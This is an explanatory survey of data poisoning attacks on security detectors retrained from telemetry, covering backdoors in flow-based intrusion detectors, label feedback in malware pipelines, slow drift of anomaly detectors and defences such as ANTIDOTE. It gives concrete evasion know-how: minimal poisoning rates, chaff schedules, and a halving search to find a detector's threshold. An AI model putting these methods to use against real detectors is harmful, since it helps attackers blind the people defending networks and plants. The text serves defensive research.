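# Adaptive poisoning of the telemetry that trains security detectors

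## Telemetry, detectors and data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker influences some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The idea comes from computer security. In the earliest known case, from 2006, researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

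Much security software depends on telemetry, the records that machines, programs, networks or sensors automatically send about their own activity. A detector is a trained model that labels this activity as harmful or harmless, or as normal or abnormal. Because networks and attacks change, operators regularly retrain their detectors on fresh telemetry, some of which records attackers' activity. An attacker who knows this can act in ways that leave misleading records for the next round of training, and can adapt these actions to the operator's defences.

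### The path of one record

Suppose a company's file server connects to an outside machine at two in the morning and sends it 340 megabytes. A sensor, either a program on the server or a device on the network, condenses the connection into a flow record, which is one line listing the two addresses, the start time, the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and the gaps between packets. Normally only the sensor writes this line, and only administrators can alter the sensor. But the parties to the connection control the traffic it records. An outsider who can reach the server can choose the timing and size of the packets sent to it without touching any of the company's software. An intruder with administrator rights can also falsify the line itself. Researchers differ considerably in which of these two powers they assume an attacker has, which matters when comparing their results.

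Sensors usually keep their records locally and may also send them to a central logging server, according to NIST's handbook, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). The forwarding software and the network's administrators can write to the stream on the way, so someone who took over a forwarding program could drop a record, lower its byte count, or add records of connections that never took place. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends checksums and cryptographic hashes. These are short codes computed from the data that reveal later alterations, but they cannot reveal that a record was misleading from the start.

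Database administrators and data engineers can change stored telemetry, as can anyone who steals their credentials. The agencies warn that the owner has to guard the data against both insiders and network intruders from the moment of ingestion. Storage holds months of history, so a single change can affect far more than one night's traffic. Storage is also the natural place to delete records, and if someone deletes the few examples of a rare attack, the next detector has none to learn from.

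Many detectors also need a label for each record. The label may come from analysts, antivirus signatures, an outside firm or a detector already in service. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, notes in the *Data* entry of D3FEND, its public catalogue of security techniques, that companies building private data sets often hire labelling services, and that an adversary can alter the labels those services produce. A false label makes even an accurate record misleading. If the 340 megabytes were stolen files, for example, the training set could contain them as an example of harmless traffic.

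Next, feature extraction code turns the record into a fixed list of numbers, called features, that the model takes as input. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used public benchmark of network traffic, each flow has more than 80 features. The engineers who maintain this code can change it, and a mistake or malicious edit, such as reading seconds as milliseconds, distorts every record in the same way. Feature extraction also hampers outside attackers, because even if they know which numbers would do the most damage, they must still find real traffic, or a working program, that yields them. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) calls this the inverse-feature mapping problem, since editing the numbers directly often produces a list that no valid program could yield.

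To retrain the model, a scheduled job or an engineer assembles the records into a training set, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its total error on that set. One odd record among a million usually changes the parameters very little. An attacker therefore has to either repeat the poisoned record many times or use a pattern so rare elsewhere that no legitimate record offsets its effect. Engineers also hold back part of the data, commonly a fifth, to test the new model. A corrupted record in this part does not affect what the model learns, but it distorts the test score that engineers use to judge whether the model is fit for use.

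In the last stage, release, an engineer approves the new detector and installs it, often as a routine update. Changing or deleting the stored record does not by itself fix that version, because the record has already influenced the model's parameters. The countermeasures in SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, include retraining from a trusted data set and returning to an earlier, validated model. These are possible only if someone has kept such a data set or model.

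### Labelled examples and learned normality

A supervised detector is trained on records labelled harmful or harmless and learns a rule that reproduces the labels. An anomaly detector works without examples of attacks. It builds a profile of normal behaviour from a period of ordinary activity and raises an alarm when new activity departs too far from that profile. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a profile in which web traffic averages 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, so that a significantly larger share triggers an alert. The initial training period typically lasts days, sometimes weeks.

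To corrupt a supervised detector, an attacker has to make the training data link some pattern to the wrong label. An anomaly detector has no labels to falsify, and an activity's presence in the training period counts as evidence that it is normal.

Operators retrain both supervised and anomaly detectors. Supervised detectors fall behind because attackers keep producing new material. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, far too many for people to analyse by hand, so security vendors have built pipelines that collect files, extract features and retrain automatically. Anomaly detectors fall behind because normal behaviour changes. Scarfone and Mell distinguish static profiles, which become inaccurate with time because they stay fixed until an operator orders a new one, from dynamic profiles, which the software adjusts constantly as events arrive.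 Even a fresh profile has gaps. For example, a large monthly maintenance transfer will trigger a false alarm if it fell outside the training period. The guide dates from 2007, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without replacing it, but its account of profiles still holds up well. Vassilev and colleagues note a similar problem in factories and power plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because the signals shift as the equipment's operation drifts.

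Each time a detector is retrained, attackers have a chance to poison its training data. Around 2016, attackers made several large attempts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, sending millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through. In another case, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues, who report both cases, note that the attackers relied on the models being continually updated. They also say poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process, and they list few documented cases.

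### What counts as data poisoning

The two current reference definitions of data poisoning differ in whether they focus on what the attacker controls or on what happens to the model. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attacker controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, whose definition matches the wording in SPARTA, poisoning introduces "crafted examples or labels so the learned model embeds false associations", and the detector then treats the attacker's behaviour as normal or raises alarms about harmless patterns. Together the definitions suggest a three-part test: somebody influences the training data, the influence reaches the model through learning, and the resulting behaviour serves that person's purpose.

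The test separates poisoning from evasion, which means changing an input so that an already trained detector misjudges it. An intruder who slows down a transfer to stay below the current alarm level is practicing evasion, because the detector itself doesn't change. MITRE's title uses "evasion" for the goal of escaping detection, but the method in the entry is poisoning. Some attacks, such as backdoors, need both. The attacker first plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to live activity. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

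In model poisoning, the attacker sends corrupted model updates to a system that many participants train together, without altering the data. NIST's taxonomy also covers suppliers who tamper with a model before delivery, and MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* has a still broader definition that includes any model trained on poisoned data. The narrow sense is more helpful to a defender because it separates false updates, which inspecting records will not reveal, from false records, which inspecting updates may not reveal.

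Log tampering and poisoning can leave identical changes on disk but differ in intent. An intruder who deletes last night's login records to hide a break-in wants to deceive an investigator, and any effect on a detector that later trains on the incomplete records is a by-product. The same deletion is poisoning if the intruder does it to keep the next detector from learning what such a login looks like. MITRE's entry covers this under biased sampling, the suppression of rare but important examples.

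Telemetry can also change without anyone trying to poison it, which specialists call data drift. The NSA, CISA and the FBI give several examples, such as a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware that an antivirus model was not trained on, and a merger after which employees open files they never used to open. Any of these can make a detector less accurate. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat slow, gradual change as a sign of drift and abrupt change as a sign of attack. This rule will catch attackers who change the data abruptly, but it is weak against an attacker who raises the level of activity slowly enough to pass for drift, a tactic that Scarfone and Mell had described eighteen years earlier.

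A harder case is an intruder who poisons the training data unintentionally. Suppose the 340-megabyte transfer was theft by someone who gave no thought to machine learning, and the company had just begun to monitor the server. On 28 of the first 30 days the server sends out 100 megabytes, and on the other two the intruder copies 340 without being noticed. An anomaly detector then learns its profile from all 30 days and raises an alarm above three times the daily average. Without the thefts, the average would have been 100 megabytes and the alarm level 300. With them, the average is 116 and the alarm level 348, so a third theft of 340 megabytes raises no alarm.

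Read literally, NIST's definition might include this case, because an adversary did insert records into a training set. The third part of the test excludes it because the intruder did not intend to affect the model, so "contamination" is a better word. Scarfone and Mell call the inadvertent inclusion of malicious activity in a profile a common problem. The fix they mention, removing the known malicious activity from the profile, would work equally well whatever the intruder intended. Intent still matters for estimating risk. A deliberate attacker would pick the days and amounts that raise the alarm level most for the least exposure, and would keep the amounts small enough to pass any check on the incoming data, so experience with accidental contamination is a poor guide to how bad a planned attack could be. If the intruder notices that the third theft caused no alarm and keeps copying files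 to hold the level high, the contamination becomes poisoning from that day on, with no visible change in the records.

### What attackers aim for and what they control

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts poisoning attacks by goal into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

An indiscriminate attack is meant to reduce a detector's overall accuracy. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words typical of legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these emails associated the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. A security detector poisoned this way produces so many false alarms that its operators may stop using it. Indiscriminate attacks are the easiest to notice because the usual measures of performance drop for everyone.

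A targeted attack tries to cause a specific error while leaving the rest of the detector's behaviour mostly unchanged. For example, the attacker may want the detector to classify one program, or one family of ransomware, as harmless. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the error affects only a few cases, which the operator's test data may not contain.

A backdoor is a learned association between a pattern the attacker chooses, called the trigger, and a verdict the attacker chooses. It leaves the detector's other behaviour unchanged. The trigger might be an unusual gap between packets. The detector then labels any harmful flow with that trigger as harmless, so the attacker does not have to decide in advance which activity to hide. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test records that the detector labels as the attacker wants after the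 trigger is added.

That rate can be high even when the poisoning rate, the share of training records that the attacker controls, is tiny. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and planted triggers in single features, at poisoning rates from 0.0005% to 1%. Rates as low as 0.001%, or ten records in a million, were enough for an effective backdoor. Performance on clean traffic stayed almost the same, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals little about such a backdoor. Features that describe timing, such as the total of the gaps between packets in one direction, made the strongest triggers, while features that count packets per second needed considerably more poisoned records. The team manipulated features in a benchmark, so the result does not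 show that any outsider could plant a backdoor. An attacker who can only send traffic would have to produce flows with those timings and get them into the training set under the wrong label.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in intrusion detectors, describes an attacker who must both insert a trigger and flip the label. It lists routes that start outside the victim's network: uploading a poisoned data set to a hosting site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, imitating the site of a genuine data set, or infiltrating or bribing a company that labels data.

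Some attackers can only add records, by generating traffic or submitting files. Others can change existing records because they have access to a sensor, a forwarding program or a database. Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In label flipping, the simplest attack, the attacker gives training examples the wrong label. This requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data to reduce overall accuracy. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies records but cannot set their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic for malware detection, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, which then labels it using antivirus signatures or other external methods. "Clean" refers to the attacker's lack of control over the label, and the file itself may be carefully crafted. Because of this restriction,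 clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned samples.

The more elaborate attacks treat the choice of records as an optimisation problem in two levels, which Cinà and colleagues use as a common framework for the field. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned records, V for a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage, and θ for the model's parameters. For an indiscriminate attack the problem is:

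choose P to maximise Loss(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises TrainingLoss(D ∪ P, θ)

The inner part, after "where", is the defender's retraining. The outer part is the attacker's search for the records that make the retrained detector perform worst. To cause a specific error, the attacker replaces V with the cases to be misjudged and minimizes the loss on the false verdict. In principle, the attacker must run the training again for each candidate P, which requires knowing D and the training method. An attacker with that knowledge mounts a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks it and usually trains a substitute model on similar data, solves the problem there and hopes that the poison transfers. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge; for example, they might know the features but not the training data.

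### When verdicts become labels

Nobody can inspect half a million files a day, so pipelines label much of their new data automatically. Dolejš and colleagues formalize this with a decision function Γ that classifies each incoming file x as harmless, harmful, or undecided. The pipeline discards undecided files or sends them to an analyst, and adds the rest to the training set with Γ(x) as the label. If Γ includes the current detector, or models much like it, the detector's verdicts become training labels for its successor.

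The detector's errors can then reinforce themselves. Suppose a detector gives each file a score between 0 and 1 and labels it harmful from 0.5 upwards. An attacker submits a malicious file that scores 0.45, and the pipeline stores it as an example of harmless software. After retraining, similar files score a little lower. A more obviously malicious variant that used to score 0.55 may now score 0.48, so it also enters the next training set as harmless. An attacker limited to clean-label poisoning, who cannot change labels directly, can therefore use evasion to get wrongly labelled files into the training data.

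Dolejš and colleagues tested what such labels do in a preliminary experiment on a reduced set of 12,500 files. They modified malicious Windows programs without breaking them, by adding material copied from harmless programs, and put them into the training data labelled as harmless. The smallest modification, two additions to the table in which a program lists the outside functions it uses, did the most harm. With poisoned files at 2.85% of the data, it lowered the detector's recall (the share of malware it caught) from 94.7% to 86.0%. Heavier modifications, at higher poisoning rates, left recall at 93% or above. When the team labelled the same kind of files correctly, performance remained stable, which shows that the false labels caused the damage.

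The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful files above harmless ones, barely fell after the poisoning, from 0.9922 to 0.9918. But the cut-off score above which the detector declares a file harmful rose from 0.597 to 0.794, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. Since the ranking was nearly unchanged, most of the lost recall probably came from a cut-off that had become too high. An operator who watched only the ranking measure, or only the false alarms, would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment covered a single round of retraining with labels that the researchers had set themselves, so it does not show how fast errors would build up over many rounds.

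### GANs, reinforcement learning and federated learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator estimates whether each record it receives is real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance. The generator's output then has much the same statistics as the real data. But records that look ordinary may also have an ordinary effect on the detector, so a poisoner has to add a second objective that rewards damage to it.

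In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. At each step it observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward and a new situation. It learns a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the observed situation to an action. In a poisoning attack, the situation might be the detector's recent verdicts, the actions might be to send a certain kind of record or to wait, and the reward might be the number of harmful records that later go undetected. The reward arrives late because the detector doesn't change until the operator retrains it, so the attacker has to plan over time as well as choose a good record.

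Federated learning trains one shared model from updates that participants compute on data they keep. Ten companies might build a common intrusion detector this way without showing one another their network logs. A central server sends out the current model, each company trains it on its own telemetry and returns only the change in the parameters, and the server combines the changes. A company may honestly compute a bad update from poisoned logs, but a malicious participant can also ignore its data and send any numbers it likes, which is called model poisoning. If nine companies propose to raise a parameter by 0.1 and the tenth proposes 5, the average is 0.59, almost six times what the honest majority proposed, while the median is still 0.1. Taking the median is a simple form of robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. A careful attacker will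 respond by proposing a less extreme value.

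## Slow poisoning of detectors that keep relearning what is normal

Anomaly detectors that update their profile of normal behavior often learn only from records they have accepted. This keeps blatant attacks out of the profile, but an attacker can still send records that barely pass as normal. Each one shifts the profile slightly, so the detector will accept a slightly more extreme record next time.

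### A running mean and one attacker

The simplest such detector measures one number per record, for example the size of a transfer on some suitable scale, and keeps a running mean m. It accepts a record x if x lies within a distance r of m, and then moves m a small step towards x:

m ← m + s(x − m)

Here s is a small fraction, say 0.001. Any other record triggers an alarm and leaves m unchanged. Suppose all clean records are at 0, m starts at 0, and r is 3. A harmful record at 3.2 then triggers an alarm.

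Now let a share f of the arriving records come from an attacker who knows m and always sends the most extreme record the detector will accept, at m + r. The first poisoned record sits at 3 and moves m to 0.003, so the next can sit at about 3.003. Every poisoned record pushes m up by the same amount, s·r. Every clean record pulls it back by s·m, which is nothing at first but grows as m rises. On average, one arrival changes m by

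s[f r − (1 − f) m]

The drift stops at the resting point m\* = f r/(1 − f), where the push and the pull balance. For an attacker with a tenth of the traffic, m\* is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

The harmful record at 3.2 passes once m reaches 0.2. Setting m\* to 0.2 gives f = 6.25%, so an attacker with a larger share of arrivals will eventually move m that far, while one with a smaller share will not, however long the attack lasts. At 10% of arrivals, m reaches 0.2 after about 1,020 records, 102 of them poisoned. At 7%, it takes about 2,330 records, 163 of them poisoned. The attacker with the smaller share needs more poisoned records as well as more time because more clean records arrive between the poisoned ones and pull m back.

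If the attacker sends more than half of the records, m passes r. The clean records at 0 are then too far from m, and the detector rejects them. Nothing pulls m back any more, and each poisoned record carries it further, without limit. (At exactly one half, the resting point is r itself, and a chance run of poisoned records eventually pushes m past it.)

The most important thing missing from this example is spread in the clean data. Suppose that clean records lie evenly between −3 and 3 instead of all sitting at 0. As soon as m rises, the detector begins to reject the lowest clean records, which are the ones that would have pulled hardest. It accepts a fraction (6 − m)/6 of the clean records, and these lie on average m/2 below m, so the balance becomes

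f r = (1 − f) m(6 − m)/12

An attacker with 10% of arrivals now moves the mean to 0.76 instead of 0.33. The share needed to get the harmful record accepted falls from 6.25% to 3.1%, and the drift becomes unlimited above a 20% share instead of 50%. But the defender also gets a warning, because by the time m reaches 0.2 the detector is rejecting 3.3% of clean records, where it used to reject none. An even spread of clean records up to the edge is an extreme case. With fewer near the edge, the attacker's gain and the defender's warning would both be smaller.

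The example also assumes that the attacker knows m exactly and can produce any value, that normal behaviour never changes, and that nobody compares m with a fixed trusted baseline, which would expose the drift.

### Bounds for a detector of web attacks

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes the same problem for records with many features. The detector starts from clean data, keeps the mean of its training records, called the centroid, and accepts a new record if it falls within a fixed radius of the centroid. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current centroid, and can add records but not change existing ones. As in the running-mean example, the attacker's best single move is to place a record on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to accept.

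The attacker's progress depends on how much the detector remembers and how much of the traffic is clean. In the table, n is the number of records in the detector's initial training set or memory, i is the number of poisoned records, and α is the highest share of clean records the operator allows the detector to reject.

| Situation | Drift of the centroid, in radii |
|---|---|
| Attacker sends everything; detector remembers all records | at most ln(1 + i/n) |
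| Attacker sends everything; detector remembers n records | i/n |
| Attacker sends a share f; detector always accepts clean records | on average, at most f/(1 − f) |
| Attacker sends a share f; operator resets the detector if it rejects more than α of clean records | on average, at most (f + α(1 − f))/((1 − f)(1 − α)) |

A detector that never discards old records is very hard to shift. With 1,000 initial records, moving its centroid by five radii takes at least 147,000 poisoned records, compared with 5,000 for a detector that keeps only 1,000 at a time. But it also adapts poorly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of updating it. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old record most similar to each new one, hoping to keep the stored records diverse. The drift was still linear, and in high-dimensional data it was faster than under the simpler rule.

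The limit f/(1 − f) in the third row is the resting point of the running mean, measured in radii. In that row, the detector is assumed to accept clean records however far the centroid has moved, so the limit holds for any attacker share below 100%, whereas for the running mean it fails at one half. The fourth row drops that assumption and has the operator return the detector to a safe state if the false-alarm rate exceeds α. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and an α of 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. This proof requires the clean data to be symmetric along the direction of the attack.

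To test the bounds, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and used 2,950 of them as normal data. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and took their attacks from 20 real exploits. An attacker who controlled all new traffic had to replace only 2% to 35% of the training records to get an exploit accepted.

With clean traffic mixed in, the attacker needed to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests, depending on how far the exploit lay outside the accepted region. The threshold was 6.3% for an exploit 0.067 radii outside, the same relative distance as the harmful record at 3.2. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these figures. The most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, succeeded when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The nearest succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

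Sending a sixth of the requests to a busy public site would be expensive and easy to notice. On a quiet internal server, a single machine might be enough, so the same bound protects much less there unless the operator also limits how much any one source can contribute.

The false-alarm guard keeps the drift from growing without limit, but it does not stop an attacker who already controls a large enough share of the records. Kloft and Laskov suggest applying the guard by holding new records back, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, before the detector learns from them. The operator also needs to tell false alarms from real ones, either by checking the alarms or by testing the detector on records known to be clean.

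These results concern one simple kind of detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of poisoned records for three other methods and checks the estimates on standard test data.

### Widening what counts as normal

An attacker can also stretch the range of normal behaviour without moving its centre much. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed this for a detector of traffic floods on Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Four directions captured most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. The detector treated variation along these directions as normal and raised an alarm when the remaining variation was too large.

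The attacker in this study wants to knock a victim offline by sending a flood of traffic across the network. In the weeks before, the attacker sends extra traffic, which the paper calls chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, until PCA includes the route among the normal directions of variation and the flood looks like normal traffic.

To do this, the attacker has to control customers' machines or a router where the traffic enters the network. The attacker can add traffic, but cannot delay other people's traffic or falsify the network's own measurements. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's data, after removing anything the detector flagged.

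Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. The most effective realistic attacker could see the current traffic on the entry link and added chaff when the link was already busy. After one week, with average traffic on the affected links up by 10%, the detector missed 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, raised the figure to 38%, but Rubinstein and colleagues included that case only to find the limits of the method. When the realistic attacker added 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better than random guessing.

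These rates apply to single five-minute measurements. The attacker can try again after a failure, as the paper points out, but an hour-long flood has to go undetected in twelve measurements, so the chance of hiding all of it could be much lower.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower schedule, which they named Boiling Frog. When poisoning raised average traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. Getting the same result in a single week took an increase of about 18%. At 5% weekly growth, the weekly filter removed only about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, the filter rejected much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same low level after a month because enough chaff had got through to retrain the detector that did the filtering.

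The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. The team had six months of real traffic, but it changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The simulation was therefore an easy case, and the detector's failure there is strong evidence against it. It is less clear how well a slow attack would work on a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic might hide the chaff or cancel its effect.

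The defence in the paper, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect less. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few large values can dominate it. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Replacing the 5 with 100 raises the standard deviation to 44 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1.

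ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. In one illustration with 35% poisoning, the main direction found by PCA shifted sharply towards the attacker's route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE was far more accurate than PCA under poisoning and almost as accurate without it.

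A median would help the simple running-mean detector too. If all clean records are at 0, the median of recently accepted records stays at 0 as long as the attacker sends fewer than half of them. But the chaff in these experiments was designed to increase variance, so the results do not show how well ANTIDOTE would resist an attacker who designed chaff with medians in mind.

### Detectors for industrial plants

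In a factory or water plant, physical laws tie the measurements together. If water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level has to rise. This might make slow poisoning harder, because a false reading from one sensor will conflict with the others.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested the idea on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. In most tests the threshold was 0.2, on a scale where each sensor's normal range had a width of 1.

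The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report, for example, a low water level in a full tank, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains, but only readings that trigger no alarm enter the training data. Poisoning succeeds if the retrained detector accepts the planned attack and still raises no false alarms on normal data.

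Kravchik and Shabtai used two methods to choose the poison. Interpolation starts with a signal the detector accepts and moves it step by step towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector raises an alarm. Back-gradient optimisation runs the training calculation in reverse to estimate how a change in the poison would affect the detector's error on the planned attack.

The data came from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Of its 36 recorded attacks, the researchers selected ten that involved false sensor readings. Neither method could get the detector to accept any of them at full size. Most pushed the readings far beyond anything in the training data, so the researchers scaled them down. The detector then accepted four of the ten, at between 34% and 70% of their original size.

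Even this overstates the attacker's success. One of the four needed no poison, because the reduced attack was already below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore concluded that the detector was robust, and their paper's title is a reply to the Boiling Frog attack. They suggested that the detector resisted poisoning because the sensors were physically linked and because the network had few parameters, which made it hard to change its response to one attack without also changing its response to normal data.

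Within a year they had revised the study with a third author and reached a different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), interpolation succeeded for most of the seven attacks, all of which falsified a water level. Because the recordings did not include the true levels during the attacks, the researchers recreated them by altering normal data. They also changed the network's last layer to limit its output, and retrained an existing model on the poison and recent data.

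When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, interpolation got all seven attacks accepted with one to eleven poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings. With sequences of 10, 20 or 30 readings, it succeeded with six of the seven but needed up to 39 samples. Back-gradient optimisation succeeded with six attacks at the shortest length and four at the longest.

Two attacks allow a fairly direct comparison between the versions. In 2020, a model of four related signals from the plant's first tank resisted both attacks, even when they were made much smaller. In 2021, a model of the same four signals accepted both after one or two poisoned samples when it examined two readings at a time. The first version was therefore wrong to treat extra sensors as reliable protection. The papers do not show which change in the set-up made the difference. The recreated attacks were smaller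 than the most extreme recorded ones, which probably made poisoning easier, but the new network and retraining procedure may also have mattered.

The revised paper also tested three countermeasures. Lower alarm thresholds forced the attacker to use more poison or made the attack fail, and the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. Longer sequences had a similar effect with little loss of accuracy. Increasing the length from one reading to 40 reduced the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 to 0.824.

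The third countermeasure was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either one did. On artificial signals, it took eight samples to poison one detector alone, five to poison the other alone, and 62 to poison both together. The result is promising, but it comes from one pair of detectors and one attack method.

In a weaker form of the original claim, Kravchik and colleagues still describe the detectors as having "a certain inherent robustness", because many attacks required more poisoned data than there was training data. On artificial signals, however, an attacker with unlimited time could get almost any attack accepted, within the limits of the network's output. In practice, a long campaign gives operators more time to notice it, and normal changes in the plant may gradually undo the poisoning. The methods were also too slow to calculate poison in real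 time for a running plant.

Both versions tested recorded or artificial data, which cannot react to the attacker. In a real plant, the controller responds to a false reading by opening valves or starting pumps, and these changes may expose the poison or weaken the attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version, therefore added a simulated chemical plant that responds to false readings. It reports that dynamically controlled systems are challenging to poison. This supports the view that a working plant makes slow poisoning difficult, but not the 2020 claim that the autoencoder itself resists it. Tests on recorded data alone may therefore make poisoning look easier than it would be in a running plant.

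## What it means for an attack to adapt to a defence

Security researchers call an attack adaptive whether the attacker designs it from a description of the defence or adjusts it after seeing signs of how the defence responds. An attacker who had read about ANTIDOTE, the median-based detector that Rubinstein and colleagues built, might have designed different chaff from the start. Without having read about it, an attacker might still have noticed that floods were no longer getting through and changed the chaff until they did. A claim that a detector withstands adaptive attacks therefore means little unless it specifies what the simulated attacker could know or see.

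### Four attackers and one changed limit

| Attack | How the attacker deals with the defence | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Follows one plan, whatever the defence does | Only what went into the plan, such as a sample of typical records |
| Defence-aware | Designs the plan in advance around a known defence | A description of the defence, or a good guess |
| Feedback | Chooses each step in the light of earlier responses | A visible response, such as a blocked connection or an accepted file |
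| Relearning | Trains the attack method again after the defence changes | Many responses from the new defence, or a realistic copy to practise on |

A fixed attack can still change over time. In the Boiling Frog tests, the chaff grew by a set percentage every week, regardless of what the detector had rejected. Kravchik and Shabtai's interpolation method, by contrast, was a feedback attack, because it took smaller steps whenever the detector raised an alarm.

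The running-mean detector shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose again that all clean records are at 0 and the attacker sends a tenth of all arrivals, but the defender has just cut the accepted distance r from 3 to 2. A fixed attacker, who made the plan before the change, sends the first poisoned record at 3. The detector rejects it and m stays at 0, so the detector also rejects every later record in the plan, and the attack produces only a long series of alarms.

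A defence-aware attacker knows the new limit and sends records at m + 2 instead. The resting point, f r/(1 − f), is then 0.22, compared with 0.33 before the change. This is too low to get the harmful record at 3.2 accepted. That record now passes only if m reaches 1.2, which would take more than 37.5% of arrivals. With a tenth of arrivals, the attacker could still get a milder record accepted, such as one at 2.2, after about 2,560 arrivals. The tighter limit therefore helps even against an attacker who knows about it. However, if clean records lay evenly between −3 and 3, the detector would now reject a third of them, a drawback that doesn't appear in the simple example.

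A feedback attacker who knows only that the limit is below 3 can narrow it down by repeatedly halving the range. A record at 1.5 gets through, one at 2.25 does not, 1.875 does, 2.06 does not, and 1.97 does. After these five answers, the attacker knows the limit to within 0.1. Sending records at a distance of 1.97 from then on gives a resting point of 0.219, almost the same as for an attacker who knows the exact limit. The search takes minutes if the attacker sees each verdict immediately, but five weeks if the attacker gets only one verdict a week, after the operator's weekly retraining.

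Suppose the operator also limits any single source to 1% of the records used for updating. The halving search still finds the right distance, but an attacker with one source can move m only to 0.02, and changing the distance will not help. The attacker has to learn a different method, such as spreading the records over ten sources. A relearning attack would find this by trial and error if the attacker has other sources to try and gets enough responses to tell which attempts worked. An attacker who relies on a learned policy would have to retrain it for the new defence.

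### A fixed attack with room to spare

The fixed attack in the example failed because it sent records right at the old limit. If the attacker had sent them at a distance of 1.5 instead of 3, they would still have been accepted after the limit was cut to 2. But each record would have moved m only half as far, so under the old limit the attacker would have needed to supply 11.8% of arrivals instead of 6.25% to get the record at 3.2 accepted.

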